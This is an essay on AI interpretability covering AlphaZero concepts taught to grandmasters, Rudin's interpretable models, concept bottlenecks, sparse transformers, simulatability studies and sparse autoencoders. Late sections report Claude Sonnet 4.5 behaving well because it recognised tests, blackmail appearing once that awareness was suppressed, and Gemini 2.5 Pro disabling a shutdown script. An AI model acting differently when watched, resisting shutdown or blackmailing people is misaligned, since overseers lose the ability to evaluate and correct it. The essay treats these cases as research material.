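AlphaZero combines a network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that plays out possible continuations. The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Ideas that separate two such strong versions are likely to be complex. In each position, the search provides a line of play that AlphaZero chose and others that it rejected. The researchers assumed that the choice reflected some concept, and that a vector v in the space of hidden states represented it. They looked for the v with the smallest total of absolute entries for which

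v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the hidden states along the chosen and rejected lines.

For example, suppose the chosen line passes through the states (3, 1) and (4, 1), and the rejected line through (1, 1) and (2, 2). The differences are (2, 0) and (2, −1). The vector v must score the chosen line at least 1 higher at each step, because without some margin a vector of zeros would satisfy the constraints. The smallest solution is then (0.5, 0), which picks out whatever the first entry tracks without anyone having to name it. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

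This method produces many vectors, some of which represent known ideas or quirks of a single position. The researchers first filtered them by whether the concepts could be taught. For each concept, they collected example positions and chose as the student the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20 percent of the moves. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. To check that it was learning the concept and not just getting better at chess, they compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. That student improved much less. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the vectors.

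The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. At layer 19, the hidden states from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games, even though the raw positions were about equally varied. The researchers kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than the same number of directions from human games did. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates. Passing the test shows that a concept is less present in the moves people have played, but a grandmaster might still know the idea and avoid it.

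### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each player first solved four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the players which puzzles shared a concept or what the concepts were.

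In one puzzle, the natural move brings White's bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens the protection of Black's king, which makes it possible for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later, even though the detour seems to waste a move. The grandmaster chose the natural move, and called AlphaZero's "clever" after seeing the continuation. This player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

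| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The article prints a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5 percent of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because eight rises, two falls and three ties averaging 0.85 should give a standard error of at least 0.3. With an error that large, the evidence for a gain is suggestive but not conclusive.

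The study had no control group of grandmasters who, between the two tests, saw either no solutions from AlphaZero or only its solutions to unrelated puzzles. This is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because the players may have learned only that the right answer would probably look strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it is less likely with players at this level, who look for unobvious moves anyway. The earlier experiment with student networks had such a control, so there is better evidence that another network can learn the concepts than that people can.

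The study shows that four of the best players in the world found more of AlphaZero's moves after seeing a dozen or so examples. It can't show how many other players could do this, or whether these four learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and ask for a larger study. They also admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common, so a player could have learned something that nobody can yet state.

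The concepts may also not be new. Most of their components, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing a queen, are well known. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it treats an idea as relevant, because it never learned rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early. They count new uses of old knowledge as superhuman knowledge too. A stricter reader could say that AlphaZero has the same concepts as a grandmaster but better judgment about them.

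### Davidson's objection

The philosopher Donald Davidson raised a difficulty for views of this kind in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), which attacked the idea that different people or cultures organize experience through different conceptual schemes. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he associated a scheme with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another. Two schemes would then differ only if nobody could translate between their languages.

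A listener can recognize noises as a language only by working out some of what the speakers believe and mean, which is already the beginning of a translation. If translation failed completely, nothing would show that the noises were a language. Writers who describe alien schemes also tend to undermine their own case. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, explained in English how differently Hopi represents the world. As Davidson points out, people can describe such contrasts "using the equipment of a single language".

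The same question applies to a network. If a pattern in its hidden states matched nothing people could describe, why call it a concept rather than a list of numbers? In the chess study, researchers could find the vectors only because people and AlphaZero share a board, legal moves and a goal. The commentary explains AlphaZero's "not natural" plans in ordinary chess language.

Davidson also considered partial failure, which is closer to what Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim have in mind. When two speakers understand each other on most things and disagree about a few, a listener can say that they have different concepts or that they have the same concepts and different beliefs. Davidson thought no evidence could force the listener to choose one description over the other. Gemma's low scores for refusals are equally consistent with a different concept of a good answer and with the ordinary concept combined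 with different opinions about refusals. AlphaZero may have its own concept of king safety, or it may give king safety less weight. For many purposes the choice hardly matters, because anyone who uses the ordinary word without correcting for the difference will predict the wrong behavior either way.

The best reply to Davidson is that a language can lack a concept without the concept being untranslatable. English had no word for "doomscrolling" until recently, and people learned it from examples and a short explanation. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim need no stronger claim, since they grant that any machine concept may be describable in natural language, though the description could be long and cumbersome. Their M − H is then a set of concepts that people have not yet learned. Davidson's argument doesn't rule this out, because when a language gains a word, its speakers can translate what they couldn't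 before.

A limitation of this reply is that the most direct evidence for a machine concept comes from successfully teaching it to someone, which shows that people can learn it. Evidence for concepts that no person could learn would have to be indirect. For example, a second network might learn such a concept from examples and apply it to new cases, as AlphaZero's student networks did, while well-taught people kept failing. That would answer Davidson's question by showing that the pattern has a use even without a translation. Nobody has shown this for any concept, and repeated human failure could always mean that the teaching was poor.

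### When the reader has to change

If this view is right, better explanations alone won't make people understand a model. People may also have to practice until they can use a concept they didn't have. Schut and colleagues chose world-class players for this reason, citing the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best just beyond what they can already do unaided. A beginner who saw the same puzzles would probably have learned nothing, so whether the puzzles explain AlphaZero to someone depends on that person's years of earlier training.

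Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model teach its user through a long conversation, estimating what the user knows and choosing explanations to match. They imagine a chess program that introduces a concept called "super_chess_37" through puzzles suited to one player. They concede that this depends on a cooperative model. Because a deceptive model could withhold information, they prefer to inspect the network directly where safety is at stake.

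A student of such a model could also learn a familiar human concept that only resembles the model's. Asking for a definition wouldn't show which concept the student had learned, because the model's concept may have no agreed definition to compare with. A better test is to have the student predict, as the grandmasters did, what the model will do in cases where neither the lesson nor ordinary chess knowledge makes the answer obvious.

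Some explanations may be beyond any person's understanding, perhaps because they use a concept that depends on too many conditions to keep in mind or would take more than a lifetime to learn. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, few important explanations will be like this. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim don't claim that many will be, and they think a new word can help only with concepts the learner is able to grasp. Even a learnable concept may be impractical to learn. For example, a defendant who wants to know why a model classified them as dangerous can't be expected to train for ten years first.

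## The view that explanations must be built in during training

A court could spare the defendant those years of training by using a model that anyone can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, compares two ways of predicting whether the police will arrest a person again. COMPAS, a commercial tool common in US courts, uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. The alternative is a list of three rules, which an algorithm called CORELS found by minimizing

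share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, for example, the algorithm adds a rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. The resulting list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives.

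Anyone can check a model made of three rules against a defendant's file. COMPAS is harder to check. If clerks mistype 1 percent of the entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

### Rudin's argument against explaining finished models

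Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. She writes that such explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that agreed completely with the original model could replace it, so one worth having alongside the original must differ from it in some cases. If the two agree in 90 percent of cases, 10 percent of the explanations are wrong, and someone who doesn't know which ones can't trust either the explanation or the model.

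An explanation can leave things out without containing anything false, so the first step proves less than it seems to. Rudin herself points out that COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime. This is useful for a judge to know and true for every defendant, even though it is far from enough to reproduce COMPAS.

In the second step, Rudin overlooks that anyone who can run both models can compare their outputs for a given defendant. Among 1,000 defendants, they could list the 100 or so on whom the models differ. But this comparison doesn't show whether the models agree for the same reasons. Rudin has a better argument here, which is that an imitation can predict a model's scores well and still give the wrong reason for them. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the simple model relied on race, and accused COMPAS of relying on race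 too. But COMPAS may not depend on race at all, except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

This is a good argument for checking explanations against a model's internal computation, but it doesn't show that every explanation would fail the check. Rudin mainly criticizes imitations fitted to a model's inputs and outputs, and heat maps meant to show which parts of an image a classifier relies on. She wasn't discussing interventions on hidden states. In one of her examples, a photo of a dog produces essentially the same heat map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

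Her claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth is also limited mainly to tables of meaningful features. When she helped predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and the team gained more by understanding the results and correcting the data. Nobody has a short list of rules that can continue arbitrary text, so for language models her followers have to build a network with interpretable parts.

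### The Rashomon problem

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) raises a further objection to post-hoc explanation that applies even when the explanation is perfectly faithful. Many different models can be about equally accurate on the same task. Researchers call such a group of models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

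For example, suppose that everyone in the training data with more than three prior offenses is unemployed, and nobody else is. One model might use prior offenses and another employment. The models are equally accurate, but faithful explanations of them give different reasons. They will also make different predictions for the first employed person with four prior offenses. Since chance during training can determine which model a developer gets, Madsen and colleagues consider even a faithful explanation arbitrary.

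The Rashomon problem, that many different models can be equally accurate, matters more for some questions than for others. A defendant who asks why a model classified them as dangerous needs to know how that model reached its result, just as they would need the reasons of the judge who ruled on their case. The other models matter more if someone treats the explanation as a fact about the causes of crime, or expects it to hold after retraining. The problem can even support Rudin's view, because a large set of equally accurate models is more likely to include a simple one.

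Madsen and colleagues propose setting the list of concepts, and how to calculate each one's contribution, before training starts. Explanations from every training run then use the same concepts. Two runs could still give "unemployment" and "prior offenses" different weights, but the shared concepts make such disagreements easier to see.

### Concept bottlenecks

The usual way to fix the vocabulary is a concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. A network turns the input x into one number for each named concept, c = φ(x), and training compares these numbers with labels that mark which concepts are present. A second function, y = ψ(c), calculates the output from those numbers alone.

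Suppose the network gives a photo 0.9 for "wheels" and 0.1 for "fur", and the second function calculates a score for "vehicle" as 3 × wheels − 4 × fur. The score is 2.7 − 0.4 = 2.3. Someone who notices that the "wheels" are dinner plates can change the 0.9 to 0, which lowers the score to −0.4. The bottleneck doesn't show how the network mistook plates for wheels, because everything before the named concepts is still an ordinary network.

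The output also can't depend on anything missing from the list. According to Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy for this reason. Hybrid designs recover accuracy by adding a side channel for unlabeled information, but part of the prediction then bypasses the named concepts.

### A language model with a bottleneck

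Madsen and colleagues built a hybrid bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that generates text by filling in blanks. They have a commercial interest in the approach because their company, Guide Labs, develops such models and offers Steerling to users through a product called Clarity, although it has also released the weights. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, the company's chief executive, Adebayo (2024), compares post-hoc interpretability to reading tea leaves, partly because random dictionaries match trained sparse autoencoders on some tests.

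The researchers first built a list of concepts by having an existing language model tag 44 million short passages and grouping about 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to label the training text with these concepts. To test the concept names, they showed people words typical of a concept and asked them to rate how well each name fitted. Across 34 concepts, machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. But when people saw only the words, they found a clearly recognizable concept just 55 percent of the time.

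Steerling computes its last hidden state h much as any transformer does. A concept module then splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a similar sum over 101,196 directions without names, and ε is whatever remains. The model scores each possible word by multiplying h by that word's weights w, so the score splits in the same way:

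w·h = w·k + w·u + w·ε

In the first section, the state (3, 1) and the readout (1, 2) gave an output of 5. If the named concepts supply (2, 0) of that state, the unnamed ones (0.5, 0.5) and the remainder (0.5, 0.5), they contribute 2, 1.5 and 1.5 to the output. Halving only the named part lowers the output by 1, as the explanation predicts.

The sum is exact only because ε is defined as the remainder, so it would be exact for any choice of k and u. A sparse autoencoder fitted after training would give an equally exact sum if researchers kept its error as an extra term. Training matters because it randomly drops ε, which limits how much the model can depend on ε and encourages it to keep ε small.

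In the finished base model, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6 percent of the total size of the contributions. In the example above, they would account for 70 percent, with only 40 percent coming from concepts named before training. People have to interpret the unnamed directions after training, as they do with a sparse autoencoder's. Adebayo reports that one stands for British spelling and another for broken Unicode.

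The researchers also tried removing ε from a smaller version, which forced everything through the two sets of concepts. They kept ε after that version's accuracy at choosing a plausible ending for a passage fell from about 36 to 31 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent.

Building in concepts didn't automatically give the researchers control over the model, either. When they added concept directions to earlier layers after the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. They had to train the model further to respond to these changes. An advantage of this approach is that the model can be trained for such interventions, including changes to its input. For example, researchers can test how much a word matters by replacing it with a blank. An ordinary model may react oddly because it wasn't trained on blanks, but Steerling filled in blanks throughout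 its training.

### What the bottleneck costs

Steerling's base model averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 percent, but used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling as within about 10 percent of these models on average. The gap was larger after they trained Steerling to follow instructions. That version averaged 33.6 percent on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4 percent average of five comparable models.

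Neither comparison isolates the effect of the concepts on performance, since the models also differ in training data and computing power. A better test trains the same network with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues did this for networks from 10 million to 5 billion weights, and concluded that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same as networks grow. Their estimates become very uncertain beyond that range. For the concept version of Steerling's design, the fitted limit on the loss was 1.94, with a 90 percent interval from 0.14 to 2.47. The comparison models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect on a leading model's performance remains unknown.

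### Setting most weights to zero

A milder approach constrains the weights but lets the model learn its own concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained language models while forcing most of their weights to zero. A zero weight is effectively a missing connection, so each remaining part interacts with only a few others. The researchers then looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do each of several simple tasks. These circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models with a similar prediction error. When the researchers removed only a circuit, performance on its task fell severely, so the rest of the network couldn't easily replace it.

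*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and looks for an explanation of each weight. It finds one for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in dense models. Sparsity reduces the work of explaining a model, but researchers still have to work out what the parts mean after training.

Making a model sparse reduces its capability. The follow-up study describes the sparse models as keeping only some language ability, and Gao and colleagues note that strong sparsity can make training harder and limit what a model can express. The 16-fold figure doesn't reflect this drawback, because it compares models that predict text about equally well, and a network made mostly of zeros presumably has to be larger to predict text that well.

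The OpenAI researchers also tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that convert its hidden states into those of an existing dense model and back, so that a computation could pass through layers of both and still predict text well. People might then study the sparse model to understand the dense one. But this would again explain a finished model using a simpler one, so the explanation would need the same checks.

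### Concept leakage

Even a label fixed before training can be incomplete. Suppose a unit labeled "sports" has to exceed 0.5 on texts about sports. It could be 0.9 for men's sports and 0.7 for women's. A later layer that computes 10 × value − 8 then gets 1 for men's sports and −1 for women's. The label is correct for every text, yet the model can use the unit to distinguish men's sports from women's. This problem is called concept leakage, and it is the main objection to bottlenecks. Madsen and colleagues, who also use the example of sports and gender, concede that exact contributions don't rule it out. An explanation can correctly predict the effect of changing a unit even if the unit's label omits part of what the unit encodes.

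*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bottlenecks that pass on one number per concept from those that pass on a whole vector. Vectors leave more room for leakage because, if the label constrains only the first entry, the others can carry any information.

Steerling uses one number per concept for each token, but its labels apply to whole passages. Training combines the numbers for a passage's tokens into

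1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…

and compares the result with the label. For a passage of two tokens, the values 0.9 and 0 give 0.9, and so do 0.68 and 0.68, to within rounding. The label can't tell these cases apart, so the model is free to use the difference for something else.

One remedy is to give the second half of the bottleneck the true labels during training, instead of the first half's estimates, so that it never learns to read information hidden in the estimates. Madsen and colleagues did this part of the time. In a small test, they phased out the true labels completely during the main training run. Language performance didn't suffer, but the match between the concepts' names and the words they promote leveled off near 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.7 otherwise. So a model can predict text just as well even when its concepts match their names less closely. In the full model,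 they phased out the labels only in a later stage of training, and the match stayed at 3.77.

They also penalize correlation between the named and unnamed parts. This is weaker protection, because the penalty covers only linear relationships, and in the main training run it adjusted only the unnamed part. It could therefore remove information about sports from the unnamed directions, but not information about gender from the direction named "sports". The measured correlation also nearly doubled when they trained the model to follow instructions.

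None of their four measures of interpretability directly tests for leakage. A researcher could test for it by taking texts that are all about sports and trying to predict gender from the "sports" values alone. A bottleneck at least provides a definite list of units to test this way. The three rules for predicting arrests don't need such a test, because age and prior offenses are already in the defendant's file and no network has to estimate them. A language model receives only words, so it has to estimate every concept on its list.

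## The view that an explanation is justified by its use

A list of named concepts helps only if someone can use it, for example to notice and correct a mistake. Pragmatists judge explanations in general this way, and hold that people who have an explanation should predict, correct or control the network better than people who don't.

### Explanations as answers to questions

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out a pragmatic theory of explanation in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On his account, an explanation answers a why-question, and the wording usually leaves part of the question unstated. "Why did Haiku answer 95?" can mean "why 95 and not 94?", and the answer is then the table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9. If it means "why 95 and not 85?", the answer is the path that estimates the sum's size. Van Fraassen calls these alternatives the contrast class. The questioner's interests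 also determine which facts are relevant.

The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen's theory is too permissive. If any fact can count as relevant, an astrologer's answer explains an event to anyone who thinks the planets matter. Pragmatists about neural networks can avoid this problem because they also test whether an explanation helps people predict what the network does. Explaining Haiku's sums by the planets would fail that test because it wouldn't help anyone predict them.

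### Useful falsehoods

Rudin argued that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. Pragmatists can also reply that scientists often use models they know are wrong somewhere. Philosophers call these deliberate falsehoods idealizations. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another. The van der Waals equation allows for both effects. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-liter container, the two equations give pressures within half a percent of each other. In a one-liter container, the ideal gas law's pressure is about 11 percent higher. A student who learns the law still understands something about gases, especially if they also learn when it becomes inaccurate.

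Some philosophers defend LIME, a common way of explaining a single decision, on the same grounds. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear equation to the results, counting the most similar copies most heavily. If a bank's network refuses a loan, the equation might give income a large weight and existing debts a weight of zero. The applicant then learns which small change would probably alter the decision, even though the network doesn't compute a linear equation and a large enough change in debts could matter.

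A simplification can also do harm. In *SIDEs* (2024), the philosopher Emily Sullivan describes a model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. As a result, it overstated farms' share of the pollution, and a later version dropped this simplification. A pragmatist would say that the simplification was wrong because it distorted what people wanted to know, which was who had caused the pollution. Falsehood alone can't have been the problem, since the gas law contains falsehoods too.

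### Can people predict the model?

The most direct test of whether an explanation helps people is simulatability, meaning how well a person can predict the model's output. Early tests were often too easy because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted output, so participants could read it off. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) avoided this by testing people on different inputs from the ones they had seen explained.

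The researchers recruited 32 undergraduates and used two kinds of model, one that classified movie reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. In one test, students studied 16 examples of a model's behavior and predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In a second test, students saw one input with its output and predicted what would happen after an edit to that input. The researchers balanced the inputs between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong, so students couldn't do well just by knowing the right answer.

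Without explanations, the students were correct about 63 percent of the time for reviews and 71 percent for incomes. LIME raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points on incomes, give or take 9, but by 1 point on reviews. A method that compares an input with similar known cases raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, give or take 8.6. The 11-point and 9.5-point gains were the only two of 20 comparisons to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about one in 20 would reach it by chance if no explanation helped. Some of the gain could also have come from studying the examples twice.

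The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped on edited inputs. A combination of four methods got some of the highest ratings but produced no clear improvement. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging explanations by how convincing they are, and is a good reason to measure what people can do with them.

More recent studies use explanations that language models write about themselves. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had people predict GPT-4's answers to variations on 50 yes-or-no questions. For example, if the original question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, a variation might be whether it could outrun a sports car. People predicted more accurately when they could read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

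This doesn't show that the explanations were faithful, since nobody compared them with GPT-4's hidden states. Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 would do very well on a test like this, because anyone who believed it would predict the correct sum and be right whenever Haiku was. Simulatability can detect an unfaithful explanation only on inputs where the explanation predicts something different from what the model does, so the model's mistakes are especially informative. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of a model that identifies birds, therefore counts a participant's answer as a successful prediction if it matches the model's, even when the model is wrong. The study records separately whether the participant picked the right bird, because a good birdwatcher could do that without understanding the model.

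### When another model does the predicting

Researchers rarely test explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database for papers on explainable AI and could confirm human tests in only 128 of the 18,254 they found, or 0.7 percent. This is probably an undercount, because they looked only at papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned such tests. They cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five had tested with users. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (2025) analyzes 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found, and reports that most of the studies lacked safeguards such as a comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations.

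Suh and colleagues give no comparable count for tests that use another model in place of a person. Such tests are much cheaper, and several papers from 2026 rely on them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, trains one network to predict a model's outputs with explanations and another to predict them without explanations. The explanation's score is the difference in their accuracy. Both networks have the same architecture as the model they predict, so a high score might reflect information that a network can use and a person can't.

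Language models are also unreliable substitutes because they can often ignore the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only a description of a classification task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behavior. On several datasets, the models' answers still matched the classifier's more than 70 percent of the time. The classifier had got half of the test inputs wrong, so a model that always answered correctly would match it only 50 percent of the time. To reach 70 percent, a model must also have made the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40 percent of those inputs.

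Adding explanations changed little, even when the explanations were very different. On the task of telling apart biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods both scored 71.2 percent. One method's main concept for dentists was about teeth and dentistry, while the other's was about professors and PhDs, which counted as evidence against "dentist".

Poché and colleagues then replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the language models would need the explanations. A fake method whose only "concept" was the name of the predicted class performed best. It revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon", which was enough to solve the task, but gave no information about how the classifier recognized surgeons.

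The score also depends on which model does the predicting. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations made a weaker language model more accurate by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own odd behavior and tested the explanations on five other models. The explanations improved the weak models' predictions but worsened the strong models' predictions, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

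### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

An explanation can also be useful for a task in which nobody reads it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help detect harmful requests. They reasoned that if SAE features match a model's real concepts, a detector using only a few of them should pick up harmful intent itself. It should then keep working on unfamiliar prompts, where a detector that had learned accidental patterns would fail.

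Researchers trained detectors on hidden states from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using 4,046 prompts. Some contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

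A plain linear probe detected harmful prompts almost perfectly. Its AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training prompts. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, where the researchers had expected SAEs to have the advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

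Part of the reason is that the SAE loses information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the hidden states scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original states. On familiar prompts, the difference was less than 0.003.

The SAE did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. One of its features responded to question marks, and this led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the flaw before the comparison, so the probe benefited too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also reveal such flaws.

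The DeepMind team concluded that the field had probably over-invested in SAEs and moved to other work. A realist could accept these results and still think that SAE features are real. Smith and colleagues point out that Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't find one. The probe is also an awkward example for pragmatists, because it detects harmful requests without showing how Gemma represents harm.

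### The pragmatic vision

In late 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues made a general case for this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Progress toward reverse-engineering whole networks had disappointed them, though they think some people should keep trying. They want researchers to measure progress with "proxy tasks", objective tests on current models that stand in for a problem expected with future ones. They also recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't look inside the model.

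Their main example comes from Anthropic. In the company's usual tests before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0 percent. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its hidden states associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8 percent. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

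Nanda and colleagues say, correctly, that a very incomplete understanding was enough here. But the 8 percent is informative only if the direction represents awareness of being tested. If subtracting it also impaired the model's judgment, some of the misbehavior could be a side effect. They call ruling this out a core difficulty, and researchers disagree more generally about what such interventions show about a model's normal computation. Nanda and colleagues also report that several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead to blackmail, one of the behaviors in question. So even for a practical purpose, they still needed to know whether their account of the direction was right.

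In another case, the team looked at why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. After reading its written reasoning, they suspected the cause was confusion about whether finishing its math problems took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, it always complied. Nanda and colleagues agree that their program is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and don't think the label matters.

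Critics worry that research will be lost if explanations must prove useful. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) adds that methods that look inside a model take more resources yet have to beat methods that don't, so the research that survives will be whatever scored best, whether or not it taught anyone anything. Nanda and colleagues reply that a task can test understanding. In one such task, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

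### Success on the cases tried

The main objection to pragmatism is that an explanation can work on every case people have tried and fail on the next. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every model that lies without writing this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish an explanation's fit to the data it was made from from its success on new data, and they count practical usefulness as a form of success on new data. The DeepMind comparison used new data, but the researchers still had to choose which unfamiliar prompts to include.

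Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that more testing won't always justify the conclusions scientists draw about how a natural phenomenon works from explaining a model trained on it. The scientists can check whether the model is reliable, by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Neither check examines how the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

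In one of their cases, networks that detected a viral infection from chest X-rays relied partly on the markers radiographers use to show left and right, because the images of infected and healthy patients came from different sources. Heat maps showed this reliance faithfully but did not distinguish the markers from signs of disease. In this case, further testing exposed the problem, because the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

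The Rashomon problem can make such a shortcut impossible to detect by testing on the available data. If infected patients lie one way in every available X-ray and healthy patients lie another way, a model that detects posture will perform as well as one that detects disease, however many of these patients researchers add. To distinguish the models, researchers need an X-ray of an infected patient in the healthy patients' posture, and they would arrange one only if they already suspected that posture matters.

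Oh and Jin think the gap would remain even if a model's predictions were right for every possible input. If a model perfectly predicted the sums schoolchildren write down but added the way Haiku does, a faithful explanation of the model would wrongly describe how the children add. Oh and Jin accept that such an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but scientists would have to test it on the children.

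Pragmatists who only want to explain a model, and not the world, can set aside this last case. The problem with posture still applies to them, because two explanations of a model can agree on every prompt tried and disagree on others. Unlike the radiologists, they can write any prompt and change hidden states directly. But they still have to think of the right prompt, and some situations are hard to create. As the Sonnet 4.5 case showed, a test may not reveal how a model behaves when it doesn't treat the situation as a test.

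## Do models and people share concepts?

An explanation in human concepts will keep working on new cases only if the model groups those cases roughly as people do. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth offers a general reason to expect that it will, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. No one could track every air molecule in a room, but a few numbers such as temperature and pressure predict nearly everything about the air that matters to someone in the next room. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth conjectures that most physical systems have short summaries like this, that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of learning system will find the same ones.

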